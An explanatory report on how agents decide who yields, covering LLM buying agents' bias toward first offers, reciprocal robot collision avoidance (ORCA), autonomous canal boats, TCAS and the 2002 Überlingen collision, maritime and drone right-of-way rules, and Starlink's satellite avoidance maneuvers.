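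If the offers are equally good, a customer loses nothing by taking the first. The evidence of actual harm is less direct. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. They suggest that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted a poor early offer. They also warn that businesses might invest in faster replies instead of better products, but their simulated businesses could not learn from experience, so the experiment doesn't show this happening. The results show a loss of efficiency for customers and of fairness for slower businesses, but nothing about safety.

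It is unclear whether newer models still favour the first reply, because the 2026 studies measure related habits rather than this one. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of AI booking agents, treats the first-offer effect as something a model must overcome before its preferences can be measured. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shoppers strongly favour options that come early. *CAVEAT* (2026) reviewed 200 shopping attempts and found that in the failed ones, the agent had often compared only a few visible products before buying an acceptable one.

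More reasoning makes agents search more widely, but they may still miss the best deal. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), GPT-5.1 acted as a seller with high reasoning and contacted 3.83 buyers on average, but it made a deal with the best one only 46.5 percent of the time. Without reasoning, in a market where the best buyer usually opened with the highest offer, it contacted 1.11 buyers on average and made a deal with the best one 69.1 percent of the time. Patience also varies between models. In the simulated auctions of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), a large GPT model mostly waited until buyers' and sellers' prices had almost met, while a large Gemini model traded sooner for less profit.

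The protocols that connect AI agents to each other and to services do not address the problem either. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists protocols that determine whether an agent can reach a resource, can pay and is who it claims to be, but none that determines which agent gets a resource that many want. A buyer's agent could handle offers in batches, collecting them for 30 seconds before comparing any. A reply after one second would then have no advantage over a reply after five, as long as the software also shuffled the offers before showing them to the model.

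## Can two agents share the avoiding maneuver?

Two people who meet in a corridor sometimes step to the same side, then both step back, and get past only when one of them hesitates. Robots can get stuck in the same way. If each robot moves to the side of the corridor with more free space, both choose the same side. At the next update, each finds the other in its path and more room on the side it just left, so both go back.

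Updating faster does not help these robots. If they start 10 metres apart and each drives at 1 m/s, they meet after 5 seconds. They choose a side five times at one update a second and fifty times at ten, but both choose the same side each time. A robot that changes direction every tenth of a second also hardly leaves the middle of the corridor. Faster updates would help if each robot chose at random until they were on different sides. Five attempts would fail about once in 32 encounters, and fifty would practically never fail.

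A convention such as keeping right immediately settles which way each agent turns. *Deconfliction of Motion Paths with Traffic Inspired Rules* (Celi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adds such a convention to robots whose safety software slows them down when a collision is near. A robot slowed this way turns slightly to its preferred side before it stops. In 500 simulated head-on meetings, all the robots reached their goals within the 60-second limit.

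The convention works only if both agents share it. When a person drove the other vehicle, the robot could switch to that person's preferred side, but it had to wait for the driver to start steering. In the trial that Celi and colleagues describe, this took about four seconds. They tested only one driver, and the robot had direct access to the joystick commands.

### Velocity obstacles

A convention about sides doesn't determine how far each agent should move. One way to calculate this uses a velocity obstacle, which is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision within some time *τ* if the other agent kept its present velocity. Let *p* be the position of robot B relative to robot A, *v* the velocity of A relative to B, and *r* the smallest safe distance between their centres. Then *v* is in the velocity obstacle if:

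|*p* − *tv*| < *r* for some time *t* between 0 and *τ*

In the corridor, suppose *r* is 1 metre and *τ* is 10 seconds. The robots have 5 seconds to get 1 metre apart sideways, so they need a relative sideways speed of about 0.2 m/s.

If each robot expects the other to keep driving straight, each moves aside at 0.2 m/s, and together they move aside twice as fast as necessary. At the next update, A finds that B is already moving aside fast enough, so A straightens out. B does the same, which brings the conflict back, and both swerve again. With ten updates a second, they repeat this cycle five times a second.

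### Half the change each

Jur van den Berg, Ming Lin and Dinesh Manocha proposed a remedy in 2008, in which each agent makes half of the correction and relies on the other for the rest. They and Stephen Guy later developed this into optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which works as follows:

1. Both agents calculate *u*, the smallest change in their relative velocity that takes it out of the velocity obstacle.
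2. A must change its own velocity by at least half of *u* in the direction of *u*. B must change its velocity by at least as much in the opposite direction.
3. Among the velocities that meet this condition for every neighbour, each agent picks the one closest to the velocity it would prefer.

The two halves add up to at least *u*, so the new relative velocity is outside the velocity obstacle. Neither robot turns back to its old course at the next update, because ORCA measures the required change from their current velocities, which now only just avoid a collision.

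In the corridor, *u* is 0.2 m/s, so each robot moves aside at 0.1 m/s and their centres pass 1 metre apart. If B drives straight on and A never updates, they pass 50 centimetres apart. If A does update, it finds that they would still pass too close, and each update halves the remaining shortfall.

| What B does | A's updates | Distance between centres as they pass |
|---|---|---|
| Makes its half | Once | 100 cm |
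| Drives straight on | Once | 50 cm |
| Drives straight on | Once a second | 97 cm |
| Drives straight on | Ten times a second | 100 cm |
| Updates ten times a second | Once a second | 100 cm |

A fast agent can make up for a partner that does nothing if it starts early and has room for the whole maneuver. If A updates once a second and detects B only 2 seconds before they would meet, A gets two updates and passes B at a distance of 75 centimetres.

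In the last row, the robot with the higher update rate may make nearly all of the maneuver. Suppose B detects the conflict half a second before A's next update. B makes five corrections in that time, which leaves a shortfall of 3 centimetres for the two to share. A then makes less than 2 percent of the maneuver, so B is in effect the give-way agent, even though ORCA prescribes equal shares.

Old measurements cause a different problem. If A measures B's velocity before B starts to move aside but acts on that measurement half a second later, A adds its half to a maneuver that B has almost completed. They pass about 1.4 metres apart, which is harmless in an open hall, but in a narrow corridor one of them may hit the wall.

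ORCA guarantees that the agents will not collide in the next *τ* seconds under these assumptions:

- Every agent uses ORCA with equal shares, and agents that meet exactly head-on choose matching sides.
- Each agent knows the positions, velocities and sizes of its neighbours.
- All agents update at the same moment.
- They can change velocity instantly.
- Each agent has at least one velocity that meets the conditions for all its neighbours.

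In a dense crowd, there may be no velocity that meets all the conditions, and an agent can then only pick the one that breaks them least. ORCA doesn't guarantee liveness either, so two robots at a doorway may still deadlock.

### Learning who yields how much

Equal shares make little sense if one agent is much more agile. Celi and colleagues divide the correction in proportion to the robots' acceleration limits, so a robot that can accelerate three times as hard as the other makes three quarters of the correction.

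Shares can also come from data on what people do. Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, assume that two drivers jointly choose the safe maneuver that minimizes a cost. In simplified form, the cost is:

*γd*_A² + (1 − *γ*)*d*_B²

Here *d*_A and *d*_B are how far drivers A and B each depart from what they wanted to do, and *γ* is a weight between 0 and 1. If safety depends only on the sum of the two departures, driver A makes the fraction 1 − *γ* of the change, so a weight of 0.25 gives A three quarters of it. The software fits the weights to the recorded driving and lets them vary with the cars' positions and speeds.

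The recordings came from pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance, with no rule about who should yield. When a faster car overtook a slower one, the model learned that the slower car had yielded more. When both cars started side by side at the same speed, it learned that each driver makes half of the maneuver regardless of position. Remy and colleagues count this as a failure. The model had averaged over the different ways that drivers resolved the same situation. A robot that relied on the result would make half the maneuver even when the other driver made none.

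*Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses real traffic data to estimate each driver's share of the avoiding maneuver, partly so that automated cars need not assume the worst of everyone and drive too cautiously. The estimates depend on what each driver wanted to do, which the researchers had to guess with a formula of their own. They also propose using the method to analyse unsafe driving, though it measures who usually yields, which is different from who is legally at fault.

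The two agents' shares must also add up to 100 percent. If A makes 30 percent of the maneuver and B makes 40 percent, the robots in the corridor pass 70 centimetres apart. Remy and colleagues designed their model so that swapping the two cars also swaps their shares. Two cars that run it on the same measurements therefore always cover the full maneuver between them.

### Boats that plan for each other

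*Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for canal boats. Each boat plans a joint maneuver for itself and the other boats, then carries out only its own part. No boat's share of the maneuver is set beforehand. Ten times a second, a boat compares 1,000 possible joint maneuvers over the next 10 seconds. Collisions carry the largest penalty, and breaches of the navigation rules carry a smaller one.

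The researchers tested this outdoors with two 90-centimetre model boats in ten head-on and ten crossing encounters. The boats never collided or broke a rule. In the head-on encounter the researchers describe in detail, each boat planned half of the maneuver and predicted that the other would make the rest. In the crossing they describe, the give-way boat planned to do most of the maneuver and predicted that the stand-on boat would hold its course. The stand-on boat planned to continue and predicted that the give-way boat would pass behind it. The boats exchanged their positions and velocities, but not their plans or destinations.

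Trevisan and colleagues also ran 780 simulations on maps of Amsterdam's canals, 600 with two boats and 180 with four. All the boats reached their goals without a collision or deadlock. For comparison, the researchers tested a version in which each boat planned only for itself and assumed that the others would hold their course and speed:

| Encounter | Runs | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
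| Head-on, two boats | 100 | 6 | 2 |
| Crossing, two boats | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| Four boats | 60 | 13 | 5 |

In a quarter of these head-on runs, both boats turned left, although the rules require both to turn right. Turning left together gets them past each other, but turning left would fail against a boat that followed the rules.

The successful method assumes that all boats weigh collisions, rules and delays the same way. Computing time also limits it. In a separate test, planning took an average of 81 milliseconds for two boats and 172 for four. The four-boat average is too long for ten updates a second. Outdoors, the boats moved at no more than 0.3 m/s, so two boats came at most 6 centimetres closer between updates. Faster boats would have to plan farther ahead or update more often, and both take more computing.

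### Climb or descend

Airliners have a simpler way to coordinate. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) works independently of air traffic control and first warns pilots about nearby traffic. If a collision still threatens, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. A booklet from the FAA explains how two aircraft with the system choose opposite directions:

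1. Before it chooses, each aircraft's computer checks whether the other aircraft has already sent its choice.
2. If so, it normally chooses the opposite direction.
3. If not, it chooses according to the positions and movements of the two aircraft. It then sends a message that restricts the other aircraft to the opposite direction, and repeats this message once a second.
4. If both computers choose the same direction at the same time, the aircraft with the higher address reverses its choice. The address is an identification number that belongs to the aircraft's transponder, the radio that answers radar signals.

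The computer that detects the threat first usually chooses its direction, and the other takes the opposite one, so it matters little which is first. If there is a tie, the computers settle it by comparing their addresses. This fixed priority rule still works at machine speed because both computers compare the same two numbers and get the same answer however fast they run.

The aircraft with the lower address also has priority if the situation changes. It can reverse its own advisory and make the other aircraft reverse too. The system allows only one reversal per encounter, so the aircraft can't keep switching back and forth like the robots in the corridor.

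According to the FAA, safety studies found that TCAS cuts near collisions by more than 90%, though it also causes a few. This benefit depends on pilots following the advisories. The computers can agree on a direction within seconds, but the aircraft take longer to move.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes the night collision of a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet near Überlingen in southern Germany, which killed all 71 people on board. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet under the control of Zurich, where one controller was working while a colleague rested. The controller noticed the conflict too late and told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS then advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

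The Boeing's pilots followed their advisory, switching off the autopilot about two seconds after it sounded. After another 12 seconds, the aircraft was descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The Tupolev's crew kept descending as the controller had instructed. BFU's (2004) timeline of the last minute quotes one of them saying "it says 'climb'" and another saying "he is guiding us down". FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the Tupolev's crew did not tell the controller about their advisory. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 13 seconds before the collision.

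The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the Boeing's first advisory to descend. If the Tupolev had stayed at its original altitude, the Boeing would have been about 1,100 feet below it by then. The two computers had coordinated opposite directions, but the controller had no part in that exchange and told the Tupolev to descend too.

The rules did not make clear enough whom the pilots should obey. FlightGlobal reported that each crew had followed its own country's procedures, and that an international clause left pilots free to use "their best judgement". The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had already stated in its 1997 training objectives that pilots should follow the advisory if it conflicts with the controller, as ICAO (2002) pointed out in a letter. In January 2001, two large aircraft had nearly collided over Japan after a similar conflict, and people on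 board were injured.

ICAO amended its procedures in November 2003, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004). ICAO (2003) requires pilots to follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless this would endanger the aircraft, and forbids them to maneuver in the opposite direction. Warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground still take precedence. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains that a controller may not know about an advisory and may accidentally contradict it. Advisories can also override ordinary right-of-way rules, as FlightGlobal reports from the German investigation.

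The software also changed. The FAA describes a newer version, whose standard dates from 2008, that detects when two aircraft at nearly the same altitude are climbing or descending together because one is not following its advisory. It can then reverse the advisory of the aircraft that has been complying. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* introduces an alternative system, ACAS X, which works with this version, so aircraft with different systems can still select opposite directions.

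The journalist David Learmount describes another near miss in which pilots obeyed a controller instead of an advisory. The controller told the crew of a Boeing 767 to climb immediately, just before their system advised them to descend. They climbed, but the other aircraft had also been advised to climb. The two passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre apart horizontally.

### When sharing is safer

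Sharing helps most when one agent does not have time to make the whole maneuver alone. In the earlier example of two aircraft 3 km apart with a closing speed of 300 m/s, even an automated pilot was slightly too slow to get clear in the 10 seconds available. If both aircraft turn, in opposite directions, each has to shift its path by 75 metres instead of 150. The maneuver then takes about 8 seconds, with 2.5 to start the turn and about 5.5 to shift the path.

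Sharing the maneuver works only if both aircraft turn the right way. If one flies straight on, the other has achieved half the separation after 8 seconds. It can get almost all of the separation if it keeps turning until they pass, but not if it stops after doing its half. If the other aircraft turns the same way, the two maneuvers may cancel out completely. A partner that does nothing is therefore safer than one that makes an uncoordinated maneuver, which is the main argument for having only one agent give way while the other holds its course.

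It is also better for only one agent to give way when the other may not have detected the conflict, uses an unknown convention, or takes instructions from someone outside the encounter. Two satellite operators face the same risk if each decides to move without telling the other. If the agents can exchange messages or reliably follow the same rule, sharing the maneuver is usually safer, because if one fails, the other still does its part.

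Where there is room, each agent can plan the full maneuver in its agreed direction and keep to it until they have passed each other. The robots in the corridor would then pass 2 metres apart if both moved and 1 metre apart if only one did. The velocity-obstacle robots also planned the full maneuver, but each straightened up as soon as the other moved. A narrow corridor or canal may not have room for two full maneuvers, and in that case the agents have to rely on each other for part of the distance.

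## Should the faster agent give way to the slower one?

When only one agent gives way, a rule has to determine which. The faster agent is the obvious candidate. If it can detect the conflict sooner, get clear more easily and lose less time, its yielding avoids a collision with the least total effort and delay. NASA and SpaceX agreed in 2021 that SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which avoid collisions automatically, would move out of the way of NASA's spacecraft.

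Suppose a ferry at 20 m/s and a sailing boat at 2 m/s will collide in one minute. If the boat stops immediately, it ends up 120 metres from the meeting point. If the ferry turns by 10 degrees, it misses that point by about 210 metres, ignoring the few seconds it needs to turn. A detour also delays a fast vessel less. An extra nautical mile takes a minute and a half at 40 knots but six minutes at 10 knots.

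The faster vessel also has a smaller area to watch. If both vessels hold course and speed, a ship at 12 knots can be on a collision course with a ferry at 40 knots only if it is within about 17 degrees of the ferry's bow. (The sine of that angle is 12/40.) The ferry can approach the ship from any direction.

### Where the argument breaks down

The faster agent often can't turn or react as well as the slower one, though the argument so far assumes it can. An aircraft that turns with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² needs a radius of 500 metres at 50 m/s and 2 kilometres at 100 m/s. A loaded tanker with a very good computer might recognize a conflict within a second and still need several kilometres to stop. The argument depends on which agent can complete the whole maneuver in time, and top speed is only a rough guide to that.

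If both agents are fast, comparing their speeds may not settle which should yield. Two ferries at 40 and 41 knots would have to measure each other's speed to within a knot to know which was faster. If the faster one slowed to 39 knots, the duty to yield would switch to the other mid-encounter. A rule can avoid this by putting all fast craft in one class, but two craft in that class still need another way to decide, such as the address numbers that break ties between airliners.

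The slower agent may also be hard to detect. A kayak sits low in the water and reflects little radar, so the officers of a fast ferry may never notice it, and then only the kayaker can prevent a collision. The kayaker can see the ferry and, at 1.5 m/s, can move 90 metres in a minute, which is enough to get out of the path of a ferry 30 metres wide.

A slow agent can also exploit its priority. If every small boat may cross in front of the ferry and delay it by a minute and a half, twenty boats at a harbour entrance delay it by half an hour. The sea rules limit this in two ways. The stand-on vessel must hold its course and speed, at least until late in the encounter, so it may not swerve into the other's path. In a narrow channel, sailing vessels and vessels under 20 metres long must not impede a ship that can navigate safely only inside the channel.

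### Steam gives way to sail

When steamships came into use, maritime authorities had to decide how they should fit into the rules for giving way. In 1840 Trinity House, the English lighthouse authority, drew up rules that treated a steamer like a sailing ship with a fair wind, which had to give way to one sailing close to the wind. Under rules that Britain and France agreed in 1863, a steamship had to keep out of the way of a sailing ship. More than thirty maritime countries had adopted those rules by 1864.

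Steamers had to keep clear of sailing ships because a steamer could head in any direction, while a sailing ship could not steer straight into the wind. Steamers weren't always faster, though. In 1889 the sailing ship *Cutty Sark* overtook the mail steamer *Britannia* off Australia. In that case the *Cutty Sark* had to keep clear, because the rules already required any overtaking ship to do so.

Both ideas survive in the present collision regulations, which date from 1972. Rule 18 ranks vessels in this order:

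1. Vessels that cannot maneuver because of something exceptional, such as an engine failure, and vessels whose work restricts them, such as cable layers. These two have no order between them.
2. Vessels fishing with gear that restricts their movement.
3. Sailing vessels.
4. Power-driven vessels.

In general, each vessel must keep out of the way of those ranked above it. The ranking depends on what a vessel is doing. A yacht running its engine counts as power-driven even with its sails up, and so does a fishing boat on its way home. Speed doesn't affect rank, so a hydrofoil at 40 knots has the same rank as a tug at 6.

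The overtaking rule takes precedence over this list. A yacht that overtakes a tanker must keep clear of it, even though the tanker would otherwise give way to the yacht. This is the closest thing at sea to a general rule that the faster vessel yields. It needs no speed limit or vessel classes because only a faster vessel can overtake.

### Craft that fly just above the water

A wing-in-ground craft flies a few metres above the sea, where air trapped beneath its wings gives it extra lift. Amendments adopted in 2001 and in force since 2003 require it to keep well clear of all other vessels when it takes off, lands or flies near the surface. When it moves on the water, it has the same duties as a power-driven vessel.

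This departs from the logic that had favoured sailing ships, because the craft is very fast but not especially agile. It flies so low that it can't bank steeply without putting a wingtip in the water. But at 100 knots it covers 5 nautical miles in three minutes, so the officer on a slow ship might have checked that direction shortly before and seen nothing. The duty to give way therefore goes to the fast craft's crew, who have a better chance of knowing that a conflict is coming.

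Proposals to make high-speed ferries keep clear of all slower vessels rest on the same reasoning, but the collision regulations contain no such duty. A ferry that gave way to every slower vessel would never face the conflicting duties that Lercher and colleagues found in encounters of three ships. But other crews would need to know which ferries the duty covers, including at night and from several miles away. A flying wing-in-ground craft shows a flashing red light for this purpose. If the duty began at 30 knots, a ferry would have to switch such a light on and off as its speed changed, and other crews would have to notice each change.

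### Does a ship without a crew lose its priority?

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary code for cargo ships controlled by computers or by people ashore. The IMO plans to gather experience with the code, then adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 that takes effect in January 2032.

Under the code, each ship has a human master who is responsible for it, however much of the work the computers do. The master need not be on board but must have the means to intervene. This requirement does more to settle who is responsible than to prevent collisions in the last minute. If a master ashore needs 60 seconds to understand an unfamiliar situation, a ship moving at 10 m/s travels 600 metres in that time.

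Autonomy does not change a ship's priority. Priority comes from the collision regulations, a separate treaty that a voluntary code cannot amend, and Rule 18 has no class for autonomous ships. An engine-driven cargo ship therefore gives way to a fishing boat whether its officers are on the bridge, ashore or replaced by software. If its control system fails and leaves it unable to maneuver, it gets top priority, like any other disabled ship.

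Leaving the existing order of priority alone seems right as long as automated ships handle like the others. One could argue that their quicker reactions mean they should always yield to ships with human crews, but software doesn't make a heavy hull turn faster. That duty would also work only if other crews could tell which ships were autonomous, and it wouldn't help when two autonomous ships met.

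### Priority for those who can't be seen

American aviation rules have also traditionally favoured the less manoeuvrable craft. A balloon has priority over every other kind of aircraft, and a glider has priority over an aeroplane. In August 2025 the FAA proposed an exception to this order for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The proposed rules, called Part 108, would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), normally flying at or below 400 feet.

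Under the proposal, such a drone has priority over a crewed aircraft unless one of four exceptions applies. A notice that reopened the proposal for comment, the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), lists them:

- The crewed aircraft broadcasts its position, either with a system called ADS-B Out or with an approved alternative device.
- It is in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busy airports.
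- It is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.
- It is over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated kind.

"Faster" can mean moving faster or reacting faster, and the two can describe different aircraft. A light aeroplane might fly at 50 m/s and a delivery drone at 20 m/s, but the drone can react sooner and turn or stop more sharply. The argument from maneuverability implies that the drone should yield, but the geometry of the ferry example makes its task harder. At those speeds, the drone needs sensors that cover every direction, while the aeroplane's pilot needs to search only about 24 degrees to either side of the nose.

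The FAA justifies its approach mainly by cost. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* reports that the agency considered requiring ADS-B Out for all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but decided that this "was not tenable due to the additional cost and burden". Instead, it planned to set requirements for a cheap portable device that pilots could carry to keep their priority. The FAA also reasoned that crewed traffic at low altitude is densest around airports in Class B and C airspace. Drones would have to detect all aircraft there and over the most populated areas, including those that don't broadcast.

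### What pilots object to

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the original proposal discussed right-of-way. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents 300,000 people, made one of the most detailed cases against the change. AOPA (2025) argues that priority should continue to depend on maneuverability, and that drones are generally very maneuverable because many can stop in the air or change direction abruptly. The helicopter association VAI took the same position, telling the agency that "right-of-way rules must continue to protect the least maneuverable aircraft" (AIN, 2025).

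AOPA's more serious objection is that pilots can't see small drones well enough to give way to them. It cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that modelled aircraft flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. The chance that a pilot would detect a small drone was far below 50 percent in every case, and well under 10 percent for drones like those hobbyists fly.

An aeroplane at 50 m/s and a drone at 20 m/s close at 70 m/s head-on. The FAA estimates that it takes 12.5 seconds for a pilot to react and the aircraft to respond, so the pilot has to spot the drone at least 875 metres away for the aeroplane even to begin its turn before they meet. At that distance, a drone half a metre wide looks about as big as a half-millimetre speck one metre from the eye. If the drone instead picks up a broadcast from the aeroplane at 5 km, it has 71 seconds before they meet.

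The drone would not broadcast its own position in return. General Aviation News (2026) explains that the FAA generally prohibits drones from using ADS-B Out because millions of them could saturate the radio frequencies and blind air traffic control. Pilots' groups therefore complained of what the law firm DLA Piper (2025), in its summary of the comments, called a "one-way visibility gap". The drone would detect a broadcasting aircraft and yield to it, but the pilot of an aircraft without a transmitter would have to yield to a drone that is hard to see and does not broadcast its position.

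Some pilots can't easily solve the problem by buying equipment. AOPA says that at least 17,000 American aircraft have no electrical system and can't carry ADS-B Out. A portable, battery-powered device would partly solve this, and AOPA notes that glider, balloon and ultralight pilots have been asking for one for years. But in January 2026 the FAA was still asking the public whether any suitable device existed.

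Two further objections concern how priority depends on location. Priority would change when a pilot crosses from one population category to another, which the pilot may not notice. AOPA also reads the proposal as giving drones priority near structures such as power lines, even over aircraft that broadcast. According to VAI's *Part 108*, the FAA assumed that crewed aircraft cannot operate safely within 400 feet of a structure. VAI disputes this because many of its members do most of their flying at low altitude. A joint statement attached to AOPA's comments says that crewed aircraft safely work within 50 feet of infrastructure.

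### How the drone industry replies

According to Ambrose in *Rulemaking Watch*, many drone operators welcomed the proposal because it would reduce their need for expensive onboard detection equipment. Their point is reasonable, since a drone can't give way to an aircraft it can't detect, and a duty to yield to everyone would therefore require more sensors. Wing, a delivery company, told the FAA that sensors for finding silent aircraft would add weight and complexity without a matching safety benefit in every use.

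Amazon disagreed, citing data from its own deliveries. It called detection equipment essential for all drones under Part 108 because drones also have to avoid birds, kites and other obstacles. Ambrose observes that support for such a requirement was strongest among large operators that already use some form of detection. A mandate would burden them less than competitors that fly without detection, though this doesn't make their safety argument wrong.

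Drones' detection equipment is not yet dependable enough to settle which agent should give way. General Aviation News reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that drones' cameras and acoustic sensors perform poorly around clouds, background noise and birds. AOPA also points to two Amazon drones that hit the same crane in Arizona within minutes of each other in October 2025, but declines to speculate about the cause.

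Several groups proposed that all crewed aircraft at low altitude should broadcast, but they differed on the priority rule. Ambrose reports that the Small UAV Coalition wanted a crewed aircraft below 500 feet to have priority only if it broadcasts. The Commercial Drone Alliance wanted drones to keep yielding to aircraft that broadcast, and wanted every crewed aircraft below 500 feet to broadcast. NBAA (2025), the American business aviation association, suggested combining universal broadcasting with detection equipment on drones. The priority rule could then be a single sentence requiring drones to yield to all other aircraft below 500 feet.

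NBAA's version seems the soundest of these. It separates the duty to be visible from the duty to move and gives each to the side that can probably perform it more easily. The pilot carries a transmitter, which takes no attention in flight, and the drone makes the maneuver. If the transmitter fails, the drone still has to yield and has some chance of detecting the aircraft with its own sensors. Cost is again the obstacle, because both sides have to buy equipment. Balloon and paraglider pilots also told the FAA that they often can't practically carry a transmitter.

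Better communication could eventually make this less of an either-or choice. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) notes that existing technology doesn't allow two-way communication between drones and other aircraft, so they can't agree on a maneuver as two airliners can. The GAO recommended that the FAA set out specific steps and roles for making such communication possible.

### Has the FAA issued the final rule?

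The law required the FAA to issue a final rule within 16 months of the proposal, by December 7, 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the agency had not issued the rule as the deadline approached. The White House office that reviews federal regulations had been examining the final text since July 10.

Predictions about the final rule conflict. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* quotes a senior Department of Transportation official as saying that "what's been out in the public is very much what's coming", which suggests that the priority for drones may survive. Ambrose expected the reverse after the second round of comments, at least for low-altitude airspace that drones and crewed aircraft share. The official's quoted remarks are weak evidence on this point because they were about the rule as a whole and did not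 mention right-of-way. Until the FAA publishes the final text, the four exceptions are only proposed.

### Speed, maneuverability or visibility

The rulebooks base priority on different things, and each basis requires the agents to know something different about each other:

| Rule | Basis of priority | Who gives way | What the agents need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking at sea | Relative speed and position | The vessel coming up from behind | Who is overtaking |
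| Rule 18 for ships | Maneuverability, judged by type and activity | The vessel lower on the list | The other vessel's type and activity |
| Wing-in-ground craft | Type of craft and whether it is flying | The flying craft | Whether it is flying |
| IMO code for autonomous ships | No basis of its own | The same vessel as without autonomy | The same facts as without autonomy |
| Traditional US air rules, for crossing aircraft of different kinds | Maneuverability, judged by type | Usually the more maneuverable aircraft | The other aircraft's type |
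| Part 108 as proposed | Visibility to the drone, and location | The crewed aircraft, unless an exception applies | Whether the crewed aircraft is broadcasting, and where it is |

Vessels at sea display the facts that determine which one must give way. A fishing vessel shows special lights at night and shapes by day, and a yacht under both sail and engine hoists a cone. Both crews can therefore work out the same order of priority, as long as they see each other and read the signals correctly.

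Priority based on a broadcast lacks this safeguard. Suppose a pilot's transmitter fails without warning. The pilot expects the drone to yield, but the drone receives no signal and treats the aircraft as one that must yield to it. The drone's faster reactions don't help if it doesn't know the aircraft is there. The FAA asked in January 2026 whether the portable devices could warn their users of a malfunction. Most commenters supported such a warning, but Ambrose reports that the airline pilots' union also saw a risk in it, because pilots who trust the device might spend less time looking out of the window.

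## What has automated avoidance shown in orbit?

Satellites depend even more than drones on data that others share. In low Earth orbit they travel at about 7.5 km/s, so two satellites whose paths cross at a right angle approach each other at more than 10 km/s. A satellite that first detected another from 100 km away would have less than ten seconds to move out of the way. Operators therefore forecast where each satellite will be over the next few days, and move a satellite hours or days before a possible collision.

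A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, 2023) explains how the US Space Force looks for conjunctions. Every eight hours, its software moves an imaginary volume of space along a satellite's predicted path. If another object enters the volume, the operator receives a message with the predicted positions and velocities of both objects at closest approach, and the uncertainty of each prediction.

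### How close is too close?

Operators usually calculate the probability of a collision and move the satellite if it exceeds a threshold. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction and much larger than the satellites, the probability is roughly:

*P* = (*R*² / 2*σ*²) e^(−*d*² / 2*σ*²)

Here *d* is the predicted miss distance, *σ* is the standard deviation of the forecast error, and *R* is the sum of the two objects' radii. Suppose *R* is 10 metres and *d* is 300 metres. If *σ* is 100 metres, the probability of collision is about 1 in 18,000, and an operator who uses the common threshold of 1 in 10,000 for manoeuvring does nothing. If better tracking halves *σ*, the probability drops to about 1 in 3 billion.

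Poor tracking can hide a real danger. If *σ* is 1 km, even a forecast of a direct hit gives a collision probability of only 1 in 20,000, so this operator would never move its satellite. A stricter threshold helps. SpaceX moves its Starlink internet satellites when the probability reaches 3 in 10 million, which in this example covers every predicted miss of less than 3.2 km. But this threshold also causes a great many unnecessary maneuvers. At exactly that probability, it takes more than 3 million maneuvers, on average, to prevent one collision.

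### Nobody has to move

Treaty law covers who pays for damage, but no general right-of-way rule determines which of two satellites should move. Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues describe collision avoidance as optional, manual and ad hoc in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*. Each operator decides whether to respond to a warning, and any contact between them is by email or phone.

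O'Callaghan reported in the magazine Aerospace America in 2025 that neither the United Nations nor American regulators had set binding rules, partly because the industry had grown so fast. Brian Weeden of the Aerospace Corporation told him that it is hard to have firm rules "when you don't know what the best practices are".

Without a rule, both satellites may move, possibly into each other. Hejduk and colleagues say something very similar led to the 2009 collision between an Iridium satellite and the Russian Cosmos 2251. The comparison is doubtful because the Russian satellite was defunct and could not maneuver.

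### One maneuver every 76 seconds

SpaceX reports Starlink's avoidance maneuvers to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) twice a year:

| Six months to | Maneuvers | Probability at which a satellite moves |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 25,299 | 1 in 100,000 |
| November 2023 | 24,410 | 1 in 100,000 |
| May 2024 | nearly 50,000 | 1 in a million |
| November 2024 | 50,666 | 1 in a million |
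| May 2025 | 144,404 | 3 in 10 million |
| November 2025 | 148,696 | 3 in 10 million |
| May 2026 | 207,152 | 3 in 10 million |

Starlink satellites made about 300,000 avoidance maneuvers in 2025 (O'Callaghan, 2026, *SpaceX's Starlink dodged 300,000 satellite collisions in 2025*). In the latest half-year, they averaged one every 76 seconds, compared with one every ten minutes three years earlier.

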